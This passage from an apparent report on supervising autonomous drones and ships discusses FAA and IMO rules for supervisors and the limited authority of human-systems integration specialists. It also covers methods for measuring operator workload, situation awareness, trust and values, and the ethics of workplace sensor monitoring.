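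### What civil rules require of supervisors

Civil regulators can impose some of these decisions on companies that do not use HSI. On 7 August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Congress gave it 16 months to issue a final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December, four days before the deadline, that the White House office that reviews federal rules had held the final text since 10 July. That text was not public when *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) described its submission, so only the proposal shows what supervisors may have to do.

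According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal would create two jobs at companies running larger or riskier operations. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including whether staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. These companies would have to run a training programme, and the FAA would decide case by case whether they could fly several drones at once.

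In HSI terms, the FAA would relax the personnel requirements and rely more on training and automation. That is reasonable if intervening means pressing "land now". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many companies objected to the ban on manual control. The ban spares coordinators from practising a skill that would decay anyway, but it also limits them to the commands the designers have provided. If a drone is drifting towards a playground and "land now" would bring it down there, the coordinator needs another option.

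Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* criticises the proposal as inconsistent because it would let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet in some circumstances and only one drone in others. Some inconsistency is justified, since the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the vehicle, the task and the interface. The more serious question is what evidence the FAA will require before it approves more drones per supervisor. Companies would have to report lost control, unplanned landings and damage above $500. The fact sheet lists no requirement to report cases where a coordinator noticed a problem almost too late, so regulators might learn little about overload until a drone came down.

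The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Early in the drafting, an IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The IMO planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect on 1 January 2032, so as of December 2026 no mandatory code governs how a supervisor ashore does the job.

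The maritime approach makes it clearer who is responsible for each ship, while the American proposal divides responsibility between a supervisor and a coordinator. A master with the means to intervene may still lack the time, but a cargo ship's supervisor usually has minutes to respond, compared with seconds for a small drone's, so the IMO can more plausibly count on a person ashore to step in. California's rules for remote drivers and assistants, described earlier, go further than either on qualifications. None of these approaches, as described here, requires a company to show that its supervisors are still paying attention at the end of a shift.

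### Too late, or too weak?

Critics of HSI complain that it starts after the important decisions have been made, or that nobody has to act on it even when it starts on time. American policy addresses the first complaint on paper. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, quotes the instruction requiring programme managers to begin HSI early and continue it throughout a product's life.

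Practice seems to lag behind. In a needs assessment, the department's own HSI working group asked for standard practices across the services, proper career paths, and tools for analysis early in a programme, which suggests that these were lacking. McDermott and colleagues also wrote in 2018 that designers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful research on working with automation. Both groups have an interest in more HSI, but they also have first-hand knowledge of the work.

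DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that the Pentagon also replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026. The HSI instruction dates from 2022, when the old process was in force. Practitioners who learned where to raise a staffing problem under that process may have to learn this again.

The complaint that HSI specialists lack authority has more support. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (November 2020) makes someone who works for the programme manager responsible for managing HSI risks. Programme managers must also ensure that HSI staff are "aware of and engaged with" the working teams, which lets the specialists take part but gives them no veto. According to the department's HSI page, HSI does not replace the responsibilities or reporting channels of the separate domains. A specialist who thinks that one operator can't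 supervise four drones therefore has to persuade a manager who is judged on cost and schedule.

Congress has tried to strengthen the specialists' position. A House committee's recommendations for the 2017 defence bill included senior leadership for HSI and a standard practice, according to a presentation to NDIA, an American defence industry association. A 2019 law required the Secretary of Defense to manage HSI across all acquisition programmes through the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. Yet the official list assigns the HSI instruction to a different office, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The two offices may cooperate well, but specialists could be unsure which one should handle a complaint.

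Outside the Pentagon, much of the guidance is optional. NATO's STANREC 4685 is a standardisation recommendation, which member states need not adopt. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* recommends that only people with a professional certificate oversee HSI work. Requiring a certificate might improve the advice, and would also benefit the society's members, but it wouldn't oblige managers to follow the advice.

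The Patriot case suggests that authority matters more than timing. By 2003 the army had run MANPRINT for 17 years and had received the warnings described earlier, but nobody was required to put them into the crews' training. One system can't show how often this happens. Patriot was designed before MANPRINT began, which made its automation harder to change, but the army could have changed the training in any of those years.

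If HSI specialists had a general veto, a specialist with no responsibility for the budget could insist on twelve operators when eight would do, and the coastguard might then be able to afford only half the stations. A narrower power would be enough. If the 90% requirement is in the contract, an independent tester can report a failure, and a senior official then has to fix the station or sign a waiver. The programme manager could still choose the smaller roster, but only if the station met the requirement at four in the morning.

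## How these human factors are measured

When a coastguard operator misses a swimmer, the miss alone doesn't show why. She may have been overloaded, bored, upset or too trusting of the automation. Researchers can't observe these states directly, so they infer them from what she reports, what she knows about the situation, what she does and how her body responds.

### What operators report

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six items from 0 to 100. Suppose she has just spent a busy hour with four drones:

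| Item | Her rating | Value used | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 75 | 75 | 3 |
| Frustration | 55 | 55 | 1 |
| Own performance | 70 | 30 | 2 |

She thinks she did fairly well, so the scorer reverses her performance rating from 70 to 30. The plain average of the six values is 320 ÷ 6, or about 53. Matthews and colleagues scored the questionnaire this way in their experiment on overload and criticism. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes the other method, a weighted average. For each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the operator picks the one that contributed more to her workload. An item's weight is the number of times she picks it. Her ratings multiplied by their weights add up to 1,020, so her weighted score is 1,020 ÷ 15 = 68.

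The scoring method alone changes her result by 15 points, about twice the difference Rebensky and colleagues found between manual control and management by consent. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same scoring method.

A high workload score also doesn't reliably mean poor performance. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, list ten correlations between the NASA-TLX and performance on demanding tasks. People who reported more workload did significantly worse in only four of them. In a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle with 150 people, reported workload correlated with how well they noticed changes (−0.23) but not with how well they spotted threats (−0.02). The single item on which people rate their own performance predicted results in seven of the ten cases.

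*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) is more critical. It finds widespread mistakes in how computing researchers administer and report the questionnaire, and cites a review that counted 68 definitions of mental workload. In the paper's own experiment, scores from the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire agreed poorly, and neither questionnaire was very sensitive to differences between tasks. The experiment tested ordinary computer use, so the NASA-TLX may work better for measuring workload in drone supervision, where differences in demand can be much larger.

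The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) covers more than workload. Its short version has 21 statements, such as "I felt tense", and gives separate totals for task engagement, distress and worry. *Stress responses in high-fidelity simulation among anesthesiology students* (Stecz, Makara-Studzińska and colleagues, 2021) explains that this design follows the division of mind into affect (distress), cognition (worry) and motivation (engagement). The match is loose, because worry is a small part of cognition and an operator can be highly engaged in pursuing the wrong goal.

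The separate totals are still useful because a single stress score can hide opposite changes in worry and distress. Stecz and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 56 medical students before and after a simulated emergency in which they tried to revive a man and two children. Average worry fell from 16.0 to 8.3, while distress rose from 31.6 to 34.8.

The timing of the first questionnaire also matters. In the drone simulation by Matthews and colleagues, worry averaged 13.7 before the students started and 6.0 in the easy control trials. The researchers compared stressful trials with control trials. If they had used the score from before the session instead, even harsh criticism might have seemed to calm the students.

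Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and others distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. An overall score can't show whether an operator trusts her drone more over open sea than near a harbour, so a tester should ask about each place separately.

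All these questionnaires depend on memory and honesty. Asking during the task avoids the memory problem, but *Dual Frequency Head Maps* points out that answering questions can wake up a bored person. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds that operators may exaggerate their workload to get less work, or play it down if they fear losing their job over a high score.

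### Questions with right answers

An operator can't report something she hasn't noticed. If she has forgotten about one of her drones, she may rate her situation awareness highly because she feels that nothing is missing. Researchers therefore supplement self-ratings with questions that they can mark right or wrong.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions about all three levels of awareness:

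- **Perception:** where is drone 3?
- **Understanding:** why has drone 2 turned back?
- **Projection:** which drone will need you next?

The score is the share of correct answers at each level. Testers have to allow for guessing, because an operator who knows the correct drone 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four at random will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% on average.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The tester asks whether the operator is ready, then asks a question and times the answer. An operator who already knows that drone 2 is low on fuel answers slightly faster than one who only knows where to look. The method suits real flights, which can't be paused, but each question adds to the operator's workload. A question can also act as a hint, since an operator asked about fuel will probably check it.

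Good questions for measuring situation awareness take time to write. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends interviewing experts about an operator's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. A coastguard operator may need to know which drone has the least fuel but not its exact altitude, so a question about altitude would test her memory of a detail she does not need. Green and colleagues write that military tests measure situation awareness inconsistently and rarely use objective measures. They also warn against inferring it from performance, because an operator can perform well by luck.

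Rating scales are easier to use. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they had available. Green and colleagues report that SART only weakly predicts mission performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and scores on objective questions. Such ratings may mainly reflect confidence and workload.

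The same review found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools it identified. But all its evidence about the validity of self-ratings came from a 2020 paper by Mica Endsley, who invented SAGAT. She also wrote the main comparison of SAGAT and SPAM, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). The case against self-ratings is convincing on logical grounds alone, but a comparison by someone else would help in choosing between SAGAT and SPAM.

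### What operators do

A computer can record every click without interrupting anyone, but interpreting the clicks is difficult. Average response time, for example, can mislead because it leaves out requests that the operator never answered. An operator who answers seven of ten requests from her drones in an average of 12 seconds, and never answers the other three, has a better average than one who answers all ten in an average of 20 seconds. Testers should report unanswered requests alongside response times.

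Interventions are also hard to interpret on their own, because a high count may reflect good judgement or needless interference. As in the tests of reliance described earlier, testers can mix right and wrong machine decisions and count each kind separately:

| | Wrong decisions overruled | Right decisions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90% | 30% |
| Operator B | 70% | 10% |

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates an operator's ability to tell right from wrong decisions from her willingness to intervene. Its measure of ability, d′, converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve (z) and subtracts one from the other:

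d′ = z(wrong decisions overruled) − z(right decisions overruled)

Sensitivity (d′) is 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.8 for operator A and 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8 for operator B. They are equally good at telling errors from correct system behaviour, but A intervenes on weaker evidence. If missed errors are far worse than needless interventions, B needs to lower her threshold for intervening, which practice at recognising errors would not address.

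The same counts also measure reliance. The framework for military testers in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) lists trust among judgements and attitudes, but reliance under decision making.

Researchers can detect the hidden strain that Hockey's model predicts by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If the operator still finds every swimmer but takes longer to press the key, she probably has less spare capacity. The extra task adds to her workload, so it suits a simulator better than a real rescue.

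### What the body shows

Sensors can follow an operator from second to second without asking her anything. Each signal has a standard interpretation and other causes that can mislead:

| Signal | What the sensor records | Usual sign of high workload | Other causes of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Electrical activity at the scalp, by frequency | More fast (beta) activity | Muscle movement, kind of task |
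| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between beats | Less variation | Exercise, controlling one's feelings |
| Pupils and gaze | Pupil size, blinks, where the eyes rest | Larger pupils | Brightness of the room or screen |
| Speech | Loudness, pitch, syllables per second | More or faster speech | Stress, background noise, language |

Heart measurements are among the most practical ways to measure mental workload. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, which reviews studies in real workplaces, describes them as fairly cheap and unobtrusive. But physical demands affect them as well as mental ones. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites a case in which people's heart rates rose because they were squatting.

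High workload normally lowers heart rate variability, but in the experiment by Matthews and colleagues, variability rose under both overload and criticism. Average heart rate didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that the students were working to control their reactions, which can raise variability. If so, a monitor using high variability as a sign of ease would have given the wrong result for these students, who reported more distress and a higher workload.

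Gaze data also show whether an operator who missed a swimmer had looked at the right picture at all.

### Turning signals into a workload estimate

Software can combine several signals into one estimate by learning from examples:

1. It cuts the recordings into short windows, often of five seconds.
2. It reduces each window to a few numbers, such as average pitch or blink rate.
3. Researchers attach a workload value, or label, to each window.
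4. A neural network adjusts its internal settings until its outputs come close to the labels.
5. The network then receives signals without labels and produces its own estimates.

The labels used to score the software's workload estimates are the weak point. Nobody can measure workload directly, so two 2025 studies from overlapping research teams took their labels from IMPRINT Pro, a program in which analysts assign a demand value to each task. If an operator is scheduled to answer the radio, the speech label goes up even if she is silent. A perfect score would mean that the software had reproduced the analysts' model, which may not match the workload the operator experienced.

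Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, tried to predict workload a few minutes ahead, so that a system could reduce it before performance suffered. They recorded 64 people who each supervised one simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. The session lasted 52.5 minutes and switched between low, normal and high demand every 7.5 minutes. They tested their models on people whose data they had not used for training.

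The table shows how well predictions of overall workload matched the labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked every moment correctly. The simple forecast assumes that workload will stay as it is. The model uses the previous four minutes of all seven components of workload, including visual and speech workload:

| Minutes ahead | Simple forecast | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
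| 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The model clearly beats the simple forecast, but it oddly predicts four minutes ahead better than two, probably because of the timetable. If demand has not changed for four minutes, the current level must end within the next three and a half, so the person will be at a different level four minutes from now. If demand has just changed, the person will usually still be at the same level then. The model could learn this pattern from other participants. Giolando and Adams likewise attribute the result to a regular cycle in the data, which a real storm would not have. The one-minute result is more likely to hold in real missions, though they have not tested the models on another task or shown that an early warning improves performance.

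Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, did test new people and a new task. Their software estimates one component, the demand of speaking, from loudness, pitch, speaking rate and the amount of speech. Thirty people did a similar aircraft task over two days. Another 18 worked beside a robot on a mock search for hazardous materials. The labels ran from 0 to 4:

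| Test | Correlation with labels | Typical error | Typical error, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, second day | 0.09 | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| New people, same task | 0.08 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| Trained on aircraft task, tested on search | 0.04 | 2.16 | 0.89 |
| Trained on search, tested on aircraft task | 0.07 | 1.66 | 0.73 |

On all the data, the estimates barely followed the labels. In the test on new people, the network's typical error was 1.78, while always guessing the average label would have given an error of 1.29. Results on the filtered data look much better because those data include only moments when the labels and the software's voice detector agreed about whether the person was speaking. This filtering removes the worst disagreements before scoring, and Fortune and colleagues acknowledge that it can overstate accuracy.

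The researchers blame much of the error on the labels, since people answered calls late, missed them or thought aloud. This is plausible because a reply that comes ten seconds late counts as two mistakes, one when the person should have spoken and another when she did. But with labels this unreliable, the study can't show how accurate the software is. Another table gives a correlation of 0.33 for new people on what seems to be the same test, with no explanation for the difference. The abstract's claim that the method generalises across people and tasks is too strong for these results. A better test would have listeners label what each person actually said.

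High accuracy can be misleading too. In *Classifying Subjective Time Perception in a Multi-robot Control Scenario Using Eye-tracking Information*, Aust, Kaduk and Hamann (2025) recorded eye-tracking data from 21 people steering a small swarm. Software then classified whether each person had under- or overestimated how long a trial lasted. It was right 98% of the time with one-second slices of data, but only 81% with one-minute slices. They appear to have split the slices at random between training and test data, so neighbouring seconds from one person's trial could end up in both. The software may therefore have partly recognised the trial rather than the person's sense of time. An employer would need to know how accurate the software is on people who were not in the training data, such as new recruits.

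Jo and colleagues used estimates to move work between people. They designed their controller for teams of several people and several robots, and tested it on 32 participants who were monitoring security cameras. It converts a sensor-based estimate and a questionnaire score into two predictions of performance and weights them equally to limit the effect of a broken sensor or a dishonest answer. Both conversions assume the inverted U described earlier. However, if the sensors suggest that an operator is overwhelmed and she says she is fine, the average will suggest that she is coping moderately well, which neither source indicated, so it would be safer to ask her.

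### Why measures of the same state disagree

Workload measures often disagree even when each is reliable. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues recorded brain activity, heartbeat, blood flow, blood oxygen and eye movements in 150 people supervising a simulated ground vehicle. Several measures responded to changes in the task, and individual measures were reliable, but no general workload factor linked them. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) similarly found several statistical factors, each tied to one bodily system.

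Measurement error can't explain all of this. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, where 1 means no random error. Two measures of exactly the same state can correlate by at most:

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

The NASA-TLX has a reported reliability of 0.83. If a heart measure has a reliability of 0.80, measurement error limits the observed correlation between the two to about √(0.83 × 0.80), or 0.81. If the observed correlation is 0.10, correcting for error raises it only to 0.10 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.12, so the two measures must mostly reflect different things.

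Some of the disagreement between measures comes from comparing different people. One operator may have a resting heart rate of 55 and another of 80, and one may rate every task 20 points higher than the other. Both operators' heart rates and ratings could still rise whenever the work gets harder. Matthews and colleagues (2019) note that agreement may be stronger within each person, so testers should compare each operator with her own baseline.

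The rest of the disagreement between measures probably arises because they reflect different processes. A questionnaire records how an operator sees her own effort over ten minutes, pupil size responds to the last few seconds, and heart rate variability partly reflects how she regulates her emotions. Which measures respond also depends on the task. In four simulations that the 2019 paper describes, harder tasks always raised workload ratings but affected different physiological signals each time.

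The paper suggests that researchers either stop treating workload as a single thing and study its parts separately, or judge each measure by what it predicts. The second approach is more useful to a coastguard. If blink rate predicts missed swimmers at its stations, the coastguard can use that measure without settling what workload is. But it has to check the prediction again after changing the screens or the number of drones, because it doesn't know why the measure worked.

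### Measuring intentions and values

No sensor can show what an operator is trying to achieve or which harms she would accept. Wojton and colleagues include trust, attention and fatigue among their human measures, but not intention or values. Intentional binding, the time-estimation effect described earlier, concerns the feeling of causing an event, so it can't measure intention or values either.

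To measure intention, a tester can ask the operator before the mission to write down her goal, her priorities and what would make her abandon the plan. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know how the mission went can compare these notes with what the drones did. Asking only after the mission is less reliable, because people tend to describe whatever happened as what they intended. Her notes may leave out anything she thought too obvious to mention, so the tester should change the situation partway through the mission and see what she protects.

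Interviews can uncover values that researchers didn't think to ask about. A useful prompt is "Tell me about a time you refused an order or wanted to." Two people should sort the answers into categories independently, to check that the results don't depend on who sorts them. But operators may present themselves as more principled than they are, and a few interviews can't show how common a view is.

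Choices between competing goods can put a number on a value. In the earlier example of the raft, dropping it to the waving swimmer raised his chance of survival by 35 points. A tester can hold that figure steady and vary the gain for the motionless swimmer:

| Gain for motionless swimmer | Operator's choice | What it implies about her weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | Motionless swimmer | More than 35 ÷ 30 = 1.17 |
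| 25 points | Waving swimmer | Less than 35 ÷ 25 = 1.40 |
| 27 points | Motionless swimmer | More than 35 ÷ 27 = 1.30 |

After three choices, her weight for the person in greater danger lies between 1.30 and 1.40. The tester should repeat the questions later, in a different order and with different people in the water. If her weight drops to 1.1 when the motionless swimmer is an old man, she is also taking age into account. DARPA's In the Moment programme similarly uses scenarios to compare decision-makers.

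Written choices have no consequences for the operator, and she has time to think. A simulator with a live picture and a 30-second limit would be a more realistic test, though she would still know that nobody could drown. These methods show what her values are and how consistently she applies them, but not whether they are good.

### Matching measures to dimensions

| Dimension | Best measures | Main weakness |
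|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gaze, unanswered requests | Looking is not the same as noticing |
| Situation awareness | Questions during a freeze | Needs a simulator and tailored questions |
| Workload | NASA-TLX with a secondary task | The two may disagree |
| Judgement | Wrong and right decisions overruled | Needs many planted errors |
| Trust | Questionnaire for each function and place | General answers hide specific doubts |
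| Reliance | Good and bad advice accepted | Lack of time can look like trust |
| Feeling | DSSQ distress and worry, private interviews | Fear of consequences |
| Motivation | DSSQ engagement, detection late in a shift | Testing can relieve boredom |
| Intention | Goals written beforehand, a change of goal midway | Unstated assumptions |
| Values | Repeated choices under trade-off, interviews | Hypothetical choices cost nothing |

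### A test with one operator and four drones

Suppose the coastguard wants to know whether one operator can supervise four drones at night, and if not, why. Twelve operators each work eight four-hour night sessions alone in a simulator, four with two drones and four with four drones, in mixed order. This gives 48 sessions for each number of drones. The testers plan each session like this:

| Time | What the testers do |
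|---|---|
| Before the study | Interview experienced operators and write the awareness questions |
| Start of session | Give the DSSQ, ask about trust at sea and near the harbour, and record heart and eyes during an easy task |
| Throughout | Record actions, gaze and heartbeat |
| At unpredictable times | Include two bad routes among 20 that the software proposes |
| Once in the last two hours | Put a swimmer in view of one camera |
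| End, without warning | Freeze the screens, ask the awareness questions, then repeat the questionnaires |
| Next day | Replay difficult moments and ask the operator what she was trying to do |

The testers put the freeze at the end so that it can't rouse the operators before the swimmer appears. In half the sessions, they also ask questions by radio during the shift. If operators find more swimmers in those sessions, the questions are probably keeping them alert, and the sessions without questions better show how operators perform on a normal night.

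The testers should decide beforehand that the number of swimmers found determines whether a station passes. They should use the other measures only to help explain the result, because with so many, a few will look alarming or reassuring by chance.

Suppose operators find 44 of 48 swimmers with two drones and 34 of 48 with four. Their average NASA-TLX workload score is 41 with two drones and 44 with four, so judging by the questionnaire alone, the extra drones would seem to make little difference. In gaze recordings, however, the operator never looked at the right picture while the swimmer was visible for 10 of the 14 swimmers missed with four drones. Using fewer drones, or adding an alert that directs the operator to a picture, could help with those ten, while training operators to recognise swimmers could help with the other four at most.

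If operators accept more of the bad routes near the harbour and also report high trust there, the coastguard should explain the drone's limits. If they report low trust but still accept the routes, lack of time is a more likely cause. The study takes 96 nights, which is expensive, but a coastguard that tested only one operator might design its stations around her habits.

### When the sensors stay on

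Volunteers in a study know why they are wearing sensors and can leave. An employee's signature is weaker evidence of consent, because she may lose shifts or seem to have something to hide if she refuses. Jo and colleagues found that asking operators before changing their workload was important for team performance, but agreeing to take over another camera is different from agreeing to have one's heartbeat recorded all night.

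Researchers and employees may also disagree about whether monitoring should be noticeable. Aust and colleagues would like to measure people while they work, ideally without their noticing, because awareness can change the result. Unnoticed monitoring is a reason for concern for staff. The project behind that study aims to build a device that changes workers' sense of time, to improve their well-being and productivity. Workers might welcome a dull shift that seems shorter, but they should decide whether their sense of time is changed.

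Errors matter more when managers act on the data. In the field exercise with a hundred robots, software classified the commanders as overloaded about 3% of the time. Suppose a detector catches 80% of such moments and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments, it flags 24 of the 30 overloaded ones and 97 of the 970 normal ones, so about four out of five alarms are false. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers an on-screen offer of help, but in a personnel file it could lead to someone being denied a promotion.

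The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as voice or facial expression, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. A coastguard could probably invoke the safety exception for a monitor that detects distress during rescues, but it would have a much weaker case for using the same recordings to decide pay rises.

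Some monitoring is justified because other people bear the risk, as they did in Tempe. But a chime like the one Uber introduced after that crash only requires tracking where the operator is looking, without measuring her pulse, scoring her stress or keeping a permanent record.

An employer can apply the same reasoning to each sensor by identifying what action its data will trigger, then collecting and keeping only the data that action requires. Operators should know what the employer records and be able to see it. Health data should go to a clinician who doesn't decide on promotions. After an accident, operators should have the same access to the records as their employer, because the log that shows an operator looking away may also show that she had requests for help from four drones at once.
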